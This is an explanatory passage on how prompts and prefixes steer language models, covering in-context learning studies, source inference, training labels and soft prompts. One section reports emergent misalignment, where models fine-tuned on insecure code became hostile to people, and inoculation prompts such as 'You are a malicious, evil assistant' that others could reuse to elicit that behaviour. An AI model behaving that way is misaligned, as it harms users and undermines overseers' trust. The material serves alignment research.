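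One way to test this is to give the examples wrong labels, which should ruin the model's answers if it learns the task from them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones, so that a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". They used 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and scored each in two ways.

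Random labels cost between 0 and 5 percentage points in nearly every case, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples. In a smaller test, even labels that were always wrong preserved at least 92% of the benefit in three of four cases. (The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points on classification.)

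Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model chose the most likely label directly. The random words made little difference under the other scoring method, which picks the label that makes the input most likely. Showing only inputs or only labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format the two.

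Min and colleagues concluded that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but that they do if learning is defined more broadly to include adapting to the format and the set of answers. They agreed with Reynolds and McDonell that a prompt helps a model locate a task it has already learned, but still thought examples were the least ambiguous way to specify a task.

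Random labels are a weaker test than they seem. On a two-way task, about half of them are correct by chance, so they contain no consistent rule. A model that could learn from labels would therefore fall back on what it learned in pretraining, just as a model that ignored labels would. The averages also hide some large effects, the largest being a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences.

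### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Reversing every label in the prompt's examples gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts its training. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, did this with 16 examples per class and scored the model's answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score far below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a model in the InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed rule. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model only fell to about chance.

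GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 differ in training as well as size. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same training data and differed only in size, up to 540 billion parameters. Larger PaLM models were also better at following flipped labels, and accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31%. Instruction-trained versions of PaLM never fell below chance, even when every label was flipped.

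Replacing the labels with meaningless words, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, is a harder test of task location than reversing them, because "give the opposite answer" may itself be a familiar task that the examples only need to point to. Large models lost little accuracy from this change, while small ones lost a lot. With meaningless labels, two Codex models, which OpenAI trained on code, did no better than chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A third, presumably larger Codex model scored above 80%.

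The most convincing evidence for learning in that paper comes from linear classification, in which the inputs are lists of numbers and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. Large enough models could do this from examples with meaningless labels. It is hard to see how a model could recall the right weights from web text.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define task recognition as using the examples' inputs and labels but ignoring which label goes with which input, so it still works when the labels are random. To isolate task learning, which does use the pairing, they removed all description of the task from the prompt and replaced the labels with numbers or letters, reassigned for every test question.

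They tested GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, showed task recognition, scoring about 10 points above guessing when given eight randomly labelled examples. Task recognition barely improved with more parameters or examples, while task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary numbers for labels as with the real labels. Task learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its dependence on model size helps explain Min and colleagues' results, since most of their experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

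The largest GPT-3 thus learned arbitrary labels in one study and could not follow reversed labels in the other. The Bayesian account can explain this difference by the model's prior, which favours neither positive nor negative as the meaning of "0", so a few examples can decide it. But the model was trained on a lot of text in which "positive" means positive, so it needs more examples to outweigh that prior. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. A Bayesian formula, which also covers activation steering, predicted how strongly the model would favour the flipped labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data.

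In later experiments, models had trouble following flipped labels, though how much trouble varied. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave models the longest prompts each task allowed and found that they still usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models did badly with prompting alone and significantly better with fine-tuning.

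Findings conflict on whether small models can flip their labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested could, including several with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks such as calling hateful text "non-hate". That paper measured how performance improved as the prompt contained more flipped examples, and a model can improve long before it reliably follows the new rule. The use of different measures may explain part of the conflict.

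### Inside the model, and at the edge of its training

Evidence from inside models also supports treating task recognition and task learning as two abilities rather than one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention mechanism. In prompts that combined several tasks, one group of heads tracked the possible labels for all the tasks, while other groups, each specialised for one task, promoted the right label for it. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition were worse at in-context learning.

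*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, shows mathematically that running a transformer block with a context is equivalent to running it without the context after a small change to some of its weights. Although fine-tuning also changes weights, this result doesn't prove that models really learn from prompts, because the equivalence holds for any context. It applies to "TL;DR:" as much as to a list of novel examples, and nobody thinks that those few characters teach GPT-2 to summarise. The result describes a way in which models could learn from a prompt, but doesn't establish when they do.

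If c ranges only over tasks from pretraining, any other task has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so the task's probability stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. This is why the transformers failed on new concepts in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that a model may still manage such a task by carrying out familiar subtasks in sequence, each using the previous result. Roish, the invented language in which every word ends in "ro", seems to be a simple case. No pretraining document was in Roish, but GPT-3 had seen plenty of text in which a writer copies a word or adds an ending.

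Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model maps the examples back to concepts from pretraining. Hardly any experiment could refute the claim that prompts only locate tasks if "locating a task" may include assembling a new one from known parts. In the narrower sense, the claim is false for large models, which can learn arbitrary labels and numerical rules from examples. It is still a good description of translation or general-knowledge questions, where nearly everything the answer needs comes from pretraining.

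### Departures from Bayes' rule

The Bayesian formula describes an ideal predictor, and real models depart from it. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports one objection based on data whose order does not matter, such as repeated coin tosses. Suppose a model has seen some tosses and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. If it generates that toss itself and predicts the one after, its prediction may go up or down. But if the model is Bayesian, the average prediction over its own possible tosses must still be 60%, because data it made up cannot be expected to shift its prediction in a particular direction. This is called the martingale property. Researchers found in 2024 that language models violate it and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

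In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models update their beliefs correctly as evidence accumulates in a prompt. They checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another and matched a correct answer worked out independently. The models generally violated Bayes' rule.

These results rule out the formula as an exact description of any particular model. They weaken it less as an explanation of why prefixes work, which requires only that evidence about a text's source move the output in roughly the right direction. Inferring a text's source also differs from reasoning well about its subject. People update poorly on evidence, so a model that predicted their writing perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. The formula's predictions of how far a given prefix will shift a model's answers will probably still be wrong.

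### Simulators and their characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus expressed the idea of inferring a source more vividly, describing models like GPT-3 as simulators. Earlier writing on AI safety had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. A base model can produce text that resembles any of these, depending on the prompt, but it was not trained to be any of them. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine how everything in the world behaves, including things that have goals, but that does not mean the laws have goals.

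On this account, the model is distinct from the characters in the text it produces, which janus called simulacra. The question "does GPT-3 know this?" could therefore be about the model or about a character. When a student fails an exam, the result reflects the student's knowledge, not the laws of physics that governed the movement of the pen. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows what one character would say under one prompt. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten retells a case in which GPT-3 answered a question badly, then answered well when the user asked how a super-smart AI would reply.

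In the formula, c can stand for a character, among other things. Janus also stressed that prompts can describe people and situations that appear nowhere in the training text, because a model that has learned language can combine familiar parts in new ways. On this account, prompting is closer to composing a task than to looking one up on a list.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the simulator framing adds much to the statement that a model predicts the next token of its training data. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes warned that talk of simulation leads people to imagine a model of the world when they should think about the training documents. Suppose a prompt describes a very expensive experiment that nobody has run and stops just before the result. An accurate simulation of the world would give the real result, but a text predictor would give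 whatever somebody would have written if such a document had appeared in the training data, and that result would probably be made up.

In another example from Barnes, the prompt introduces a blog post but includes only its title, followed by a question about what the post says about the history of the field. The completion describes the missing post in confident detail. Web pages often lose text when software strips out an image or a frame, so the training data probably contained many discussions of missing passages. Barnes also expected long simulations to go wrong, because a model's errors accumulate and its output soon stops resembling the text it learned to predict.

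One commenter on Barnes's post defended the simulators account as a correction to two worse ideas, that a base model is a rational agent and that it is a parrot with no grasp of what it repeats. The account also emphasises that the training text comes from many people, which the term "next-token predictor" leaves out. This seems a fair defence of the account's value in teaching, though all of it follows from the formula once c includes authors. Janus's distinction between model and character has outlasted the word "simulator". Marks and colleagues apply the distinction to today's assistants, but leave open whether the model behind the character might have some agency of its own.

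The two descriptions sometimes suggest different predictions. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* asked for reviews of nonexistent films, written by fictional characters known for their honesty. A faithful simulation of an honest character would admit to never having heard of the film, but the model wrote the reviews. Published reviews almost never say that the reviewer has not heard of the film, so a request for a review is strong evidence that the text will discuss the plot and the acting, and the character's honesty is much weaker evidence that it won't.

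## Whether a prefix can raise the quality of the output

If a base model infers who is writing, the quality of its output should rise or fall with how good the author of the prefix seems. In the invented example of careful and careless sources, a strong enough prefix raised accuracy from 54% to 88%. With real models, researchers have found it easier to worsen the output than to improve it.

### Bugs in the prompt

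OpenAI trained its Codex models on Python code from GitHub. Much of that code contains mistakes, and a faulty function is more likely than a correct one to appear near other faulty functions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether Codex had learned this pattern. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. For each of 30 problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug.

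Chen and colleagues tested Codex with three versions of a prompt, running each on 158 problems. One version gave three problems with correct solutions before the new problem, another gave three with subtly wrong solutions, and the last gave only the new problem. The new problem was never one of the three solved ones, so Codex did not have to build on faulty code.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses the experiment, notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Adding a comment that told Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The Bayesian account can explain this, because programmers who write bugs also want correct code, so the comment is weak evidence that the programmer is careful.

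The gap may grow because larger models are better at detecting a careless programmer, but a gap in percentage points can also grow because larger models solve more problems after clean examples. If buggy examples always halved the pass rate, a model that solved 10% of problems after clean examples would lose 5 points, and one that solved 30% would lose 15.

Buggy examples might also confuse the model simply because they are unusual. Chen and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos.

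A later test found a much bigger drop, but it is weaker evidence about inferred authors. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four code models the first part of a solution and had them finish it. On problems from HumanEval, the pass rate was between 41.1% and 54.9% when the first part was sound, and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained a potential bug. The models did have to build on the faulty code in this test, so even a competent continuation could fail. One cause of failure was that the models' usual completions didn't change when the bug was present, which suggests that the models missed the bug rather than imitated a worse programmer.

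### Professor Smith and the conspiracy theorist

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tried to make GPT-3's answers both more and less truthful. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. They judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Under their rules, "I have no comment" counts as true, though it is usually uninformative.

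The default prefix is six trivia questions with sensible answers. The "helpful" prefix has the same six questions but attributes the answers to a Professor Smith, who has been told to research each answer carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" prefix has three questions answered by a conspiracy theorist. The table gives results for the largest GPT-3 with these and three other prefixes.

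| Prefix | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Trivia questions answered by Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |
| Chat between two internet users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
| Blog post by "Alex9137" | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |

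The Professor Smith prefix nearly tripled the share of true answers, but mostly by making GPT-3 decline to answer more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about 3 points, slightly less than with the anonymous blogger prefix. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 87% on the same measure. The Professor Smith prefix still helped users by exposing them to fewer confident falsehoods, as the share of answers that were informative but false fell from 79% to 42%.

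The default prefix was also at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues had used it to test their early questions on GPT-3 and dropped those the model consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote the other 380 without testing them. On those 380, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) still rose from 0.28 with the default prefix to 0.60 with Professor Smith, so the selection does not explain the gain in truthfulness. It might explain the much smaller gain in answers that were both true and informative.

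The conspiracy theorist prefix had a clearer effect on quality. The share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 18.2% to 10.9%, though GPT-3 gave definite answers about as often as before. When asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, it answered that the government will harvest your organs and kill you.

The Professor Smith prefix combines a professor persona with explicit instructions, including the exact words to use when in doubt, so it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from the persona. A cleaner test would compare this prefix with one that gives the same instructions to a careless student.

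Improvement is also difficult on these questions because many otherwise careful writers share the misconceptions. The smallest GPT-3 gave true answers 37.0% of the time with the default prefix, and the largest 20.4%. The smallest model's answer to the mirror question was "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to larger models being better at learning what people write, including their mistakes.

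### A chess model that underestimates its player

Chess allows a cleaner test of whether a model infers an author's ability, because players have numerical ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on the records of 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or shown a board. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model was not just reproducing memorized games.

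The records did not include the players' ratings, but a model that can estimate a player's skill will predict that player's moves better. Karvonen looked for such an estimate with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. He trained the probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, using activations between turns 25 and 35. The ratings came from the game database, which listed each player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength.

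The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model. It was right 69.3% of the time on a network of the same design with random weights, because even an untrained network passes along some information about the moves. The difference between the two figures is therefore a better measure of what the model had learned. Karvonen had first tried to predict the exact rating, but most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, who are similar enough to be hard to tell apart.

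Karvonen then tested whether the estimate affected how the models played. They played against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. Some games began normally, and others began with 20 random moves. Random moves resemble those of very weak players, so a model that predicts what such players would do next should play badly. The 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6% in normal games to 16.7% in games with random openings. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

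To reverse the effect, he computed the model's average activation in 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average in 2,000 games by weak ones. He added a multiple of the difference, a skill vector, to the model's activations as it played. The table shows scores over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model | Opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
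|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, adding the vector multiplied the 16-layer model's score by 2.6 and recovered half of what it had lost. The model had been able to play better but was predicting the moves of players who could not. The vector changed neither the position nor the game record, so a hopeless position or a board the model could no longer follow can explain at most the other half of the loss. Karvonen reports the best results from several settings, so a vector chosen without trial and error might recover less. Subtracting the vector lowered the score, but this is weaker evidence because many kinds of interference could make a model play worse. Karvonen did check that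 more than 98% of the model's moves were still legal.

The experiment connects the two meanings of "latent space". A player's skill is a latent variable in the statistical sense because it helps explain the moves but isn't in the record. In the trained model, skill also corresponds to a direction in activation space, and moving along that direction changes play as better evidence about the player should. The latent-variable formula alone does not guarantee this match.

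Karvonen also found that the probe for skill was most accurate at the last layer, while probes for piece positions did best at earlier layers. He suggests that the model works out possible moves and estimates the player's skill in parallel, and that the estimate then influences which move it chooses. This evidence covers one variable in small models of a single game. Ordinary prose has no equivalent of an Elo rating, so it is harder to check whether a model has estimated how careful a writer is.

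### Labels in the training text

To get good work from an ordinary base model, a user has to find words that good authors are much more likely than bad authors to write. Developers can make this easier by adding labels to the training text, so that the model learns what each label means. Chen and colleagues suggested labeling Codex's training code by quality and then beginning every prompt with the label for high quality.

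Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) had already built a language model, *CTRL*, around such labels, which they called control codes. Every sequence in the 1.63-billion-parameter model's training text began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Reviews or Horror. The model therefore learned p(x | c), the probability of a text given its source. When given the Horror code followed by "A knife", CTRL wrote about a screaming woman and a spider. With the Reviews code instead, it wrote that a knife is a tool and this one does the job well.

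Users could also combine codes. "Reviews" with a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0 a complaint about a flimsy phone case. The rating controls how satisfied the reviewer is, not how well the review is written. Some training documents began with their web addresses, and users could invent new ones. Given a made-up news address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair when the address contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The first address was dated September 2007, after Blair had left office, so the article matched the address but was inaccurate.

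CTRL can also guess which source a text comes from. Keskar and colleagues did this by applying Bayes' rule with equal prior weight for every source. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three sources were Reddit forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three.

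In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled training text by quality instead of source. In one experiment, they used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it based on the score. After training, they started each completion with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score over 4,096 completions was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers.

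Korbak and colleagues also tried a simpler method, discarding the documents with the worst average scores. It worked well, but in two of their three experiments it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did. A model trained with markers still learns from the bad text, including its facts and grammar, without imitating it after a "good" marker. The markers worked better when they were present from the start of training. In an experiment on leaking personal details, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 when they were introduced halfway through (lower is better).

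In the third experiment, the markers recorded whether each line of Python code followed the language's official style guide. The model trained with them wrote tidier code but solved fewer HumanEval problems than a model trained without markers. The scoring program had measured only layout, so a "good" marker did not mean that the code was correct. All these models were small, with 124 million parameters, and adversarial prompts could still make them behave worse.

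### Web addresses as labels

Scoring every sentence takes extra computation, but most text from the web already comes with a label, its address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Their main 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A model trained without the names averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

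A user can choose a web address to put before a question. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The Fact Monster score is one of the better demonstrations that a prefix can raise accuracy, because the address contains no instructions or information about the questions. The small drop for 4chan could easily be noise, since each test used 1,000 questions.

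The gain was much smaller when the prompt also included five solved examples. In that setting, Gao and colleagues invented a suitable web address for each of the ten tests, without trying alternatives, and the average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The solved examples probably already supplied most of what the address could add. The same addresses barely changed the ordinary model's average, which went from 55.7% to 55.8%. But Wikipedia's address made both models' writing less toxic, so ordinary pretraining must teach a model something about what addresses mean.

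Faster learning and better steering seem to have different causes. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model still averaged 56.7%, so marking which documents shared an address was enough to speed up learning. But an invented address can only steer a model that has learned what the words in it mean.

Later work found that labels do not always help training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels sped up pretraining, but coarse ones made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels can impair a model's ability to infer hidden properties from a short text. The Bayesian account would predict this, because a model that is always given the source is trained less to infer it from the text. Such a model might be easier to steer with a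 label but harder with ordinary words.

### Naming a bad trait to keep it out

A label can also keep a model from picking up a habit in its training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every example. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned the capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

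This is probably because the instruction makes the Spanish predictable, which leaves training less to change. Next-token training pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10, while the push toward capitals stays as strong as before.

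Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training but not before it.

A more practical use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general, for instance by expressing hostility to people. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples prevented most of the general bad behavior. The model still learned to write insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described only general malice. A similar instruction that mentioned no fault did not prevent the general bad behavior.

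The method resembles Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker, except that the label is a phrase the model can already interpret. It has the same weakness, because anyone can still prompt for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out the general misbehaviour, although that sentence was not used in training and contained no request for that misbehaviour. They could not fully explain this.

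Inoculation also depends on finding an instruction that produces the trait. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training left less of it afterwards. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to elicit the behaviour in tests of emergent misalignment, perhaps because the models were refusing harmful requests. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

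### How far a prefix can go

A prefix can select the best behaviour that a model has learned to predict, but it cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. In the chess experiment, for example, the skill vector raised the larger model's score by less than 3 points after a normal opening. Karvonen suggests this may be because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the models' own level, so they gained little from imitating even stronger players. Making the vector much larger led to illegal moves and random characters rather than stronger play.

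Whether a model can do better than all of its sources is disputed. One argument in favor relies on averaging. Suppose a thousand writers each get any given question right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a model is trained on their writing, a sampled answer will be right 60% of the time, but greedy decoding gives the most common answer, which will almost always be right. The argument fails when the writers share a mistake. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding in their main test, and GPT-3 still repeated common misconceptions.

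A model might also surpass its sources by combining what different people know. CTRL could continue a French sentence as a post on an American politics forum, although Keskar and colleagues found no such posts in its training text. Similarly, a user could write a prefix requesting a chemist's knowledge and a novelist's prose, even if no single author had both. The combination would be new, but the model must still have learned each ability from someone.

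Using a prefix to ask for an author better than any in the training text is less promising. Nearly all documents attributed to a superhuman intelligence are fiction, so such a prefix is strong evidence that a human novelist is writing. Further training can avoid this problem by rewarding correct answers, whether or not anyone has written them before. With a prefix alone, the model predicts text of the kind it learned from, and none of these experiments compared its output with the best work in the training data.

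## Prefixes learned by gradient descent

Someone writing a prompt by hand can try perhaps a few dozen wordings. A computer with labelled examples can try many more, and it can also use the gradient, a list of how much the model's score would change if each number in the calculation changed slightly. Developers normally use gradients to adjust a model's parameters in small steps, which is called gradient descent. They can also use gradient descent to adjust the prefix while keeping the parameters fixed.

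### Searching over real tokens

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained to fill in blanks in a text rather than continue it. To classify a film review, it gave the model the review, a few "trigger" tokens that were the same for every review, and a blank. Some words in the blank counted as a positive verdict and others as a negative one.

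Gradient descent needs small steps, but tokens are discrete, so the search uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens. Each token enters the network as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. The dot product of a candidate's embedding and the gradient at one trigger position roughly estimates how much more probable the correct labels would become with that candidate there. The program ranks the whole vocabulary by this estimate, runs the model with each of the top 10 or 100 candidates, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

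The best prompt for RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, RoBERTa labelled 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was" and 96.7% after full fine-tuning. BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2% with the handwritten prompt to 82.3% with a learned one. Only one handwritten prompt was tried, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of searching for a better prompt.

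Some words in the winning prompt make sense for the task, even though the prompt isn't a sentence. "Atmosphere" and "dialogue" are common in film reviews, and "totally" often comes before an adjective. Like a choice among twenty written prompts, the search can pass on only a little information from the labels. Five tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can carry at most 78 bits, and the verdict words about 160 more, so nearly everything RoBERTa used to classify the reviews must have come from pretraining.

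### Replacing tokens with vectors

A soft prompt is a prefix made of trained vectors, which need not match the embedding of any real token. Because vectors can change by small amounts, ordinary gradient descent works on them. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used the simplest version, prompt tuning:

1. Freeze all the model's weights.
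2. Place k vectors, each the size of an embedding, before the embeddings of the input. Their starting values can be random or copied from real words.
3. Run the model on a batch of labelled examples and compute the loss, L(P) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ), where P stands for the k vectors, xᵢ for an input and yᵢ for its correct answer.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to P, and move P a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
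5. Repeat, and keep the version of P that does best on examples held out from training.

Lester and colleagues typically trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. They used Google's T5 models, which had been trained to fill in gaps in text, so they first trained the models further to continue text. Without this extra training, prompt tuning worked well on only two of the five model sizes. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label and either copied parts of the input or output nothing.

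In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained numbers at every layer instead of only at the input. In an attention layer, each token has a key, which helps determine how strongly other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The network normally computes both from the layer below, but in prefix-tuning, training determines the keys and values at the prefix positions. Li and Liang found that adjusting them directly made training unstable and the results slightly worse, so they trained a smaller table of numbers and an extra network that converted it into keys and values. After training, they kept only the keys and values.

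Li and Liang used a five-position prefix to make GPT-2 Medium turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. That model has 345 million parameters and 24 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers. The prefix therefore contains

5 positions × 24 layers × 2 × 1,024 = 245,760 numbers,

or about 0.07% of the size of the model. A soft prompt of the same length, at the input only, would contain 5 × 1,024 = 5,120. For the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, a soft prompt of 100 vectors has 409,600 numbers, or about 0.004% of the model.

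The saving matters to anyone who runs many tasks, because full fine-tuning produces a separate 11-billion-parameter model for each task, whereas learned prefixes can share a single model. That model can process requests for different tasks in the same batch, each with its task's prefix.

### How learned prefixes compare with full fine-tuning

Li and Liang compared the two methods on three datasets in which the task is to describe structured facts in writing. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

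| Test | GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | GPT-2 Medium, prefix | GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned | GPT-2 Large, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants (E2E) | 68.2 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| WebNLG, topics seen in training | 64.2 | 62.9 | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| WebNLG, new topics | 27.7 | 45.6 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| Mixed topics (DART) | 46.2 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 46.7 |

The prefix did much better than fine-tuning on new topics, perhaps because it left the model's general knowledge intact. Its lead shrank from about 18 points to 5 on the larger model. The prefix also did better with only 50 to 500 training examples. Fine-tuning did better on a harder task, summarising news articles with the BART model, where it had a ROUGE score of 37.3 against 36.1 for a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model.

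When Li and Liang trained vectors only at the input of GPT-2 Medium, the restaurant score fell from 69.7 to 62.2 at best. Lester and colleagues found that input vectors alone can be enough in a larger model. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning was clearly worse than fine-tuning for small T5 models, but the gap shrank as the models grew, until the two were about equal at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a single trained vector gave strong results.

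A prompt-tuned T5 with 783 million parameters also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same tasks. But GPT-3 had only a few solved examples in a written prompt, while the soft prompts were trained on complete training sets of 250 to about 100,000 examples. The result shows how much labelled data can help a frozen model, but not how much of the gap comes from using vectors instead of words.

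Lester and colleagues also trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other sources. On textbook questions, T5 scored 66.8 with the soft prompt and 54.3 with fine-tuning. On the five other datasets, the difference was less than 2 points either way, so the soft prompt's advantage on unfamiliar material may depend heavily on the source.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

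Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a limit on what any prefix can do to a single attention head. Consider one token that is gathering information from n content tokens. The head gives each content token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ), summed over the content tokens

The head's output is the weighted average of their values, t = Σ aⱼvⱼ. Now add one prefix vector, with score s₀ and value v₀. The weights become

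b₀ = exp(s₀) / [exp(s₀) + Σ exp(sᵣ)]

bⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₀) + Σ exp(sᵣ)] = (1 − b₀) × aⱼ

The prefix adds a term to the denominator and leaves the other numerators alone. Every content weight therefore shrinks by the same factor, 1 − b₀, and the new output is

t′ = b₀v₀ + (1 − b₀)t

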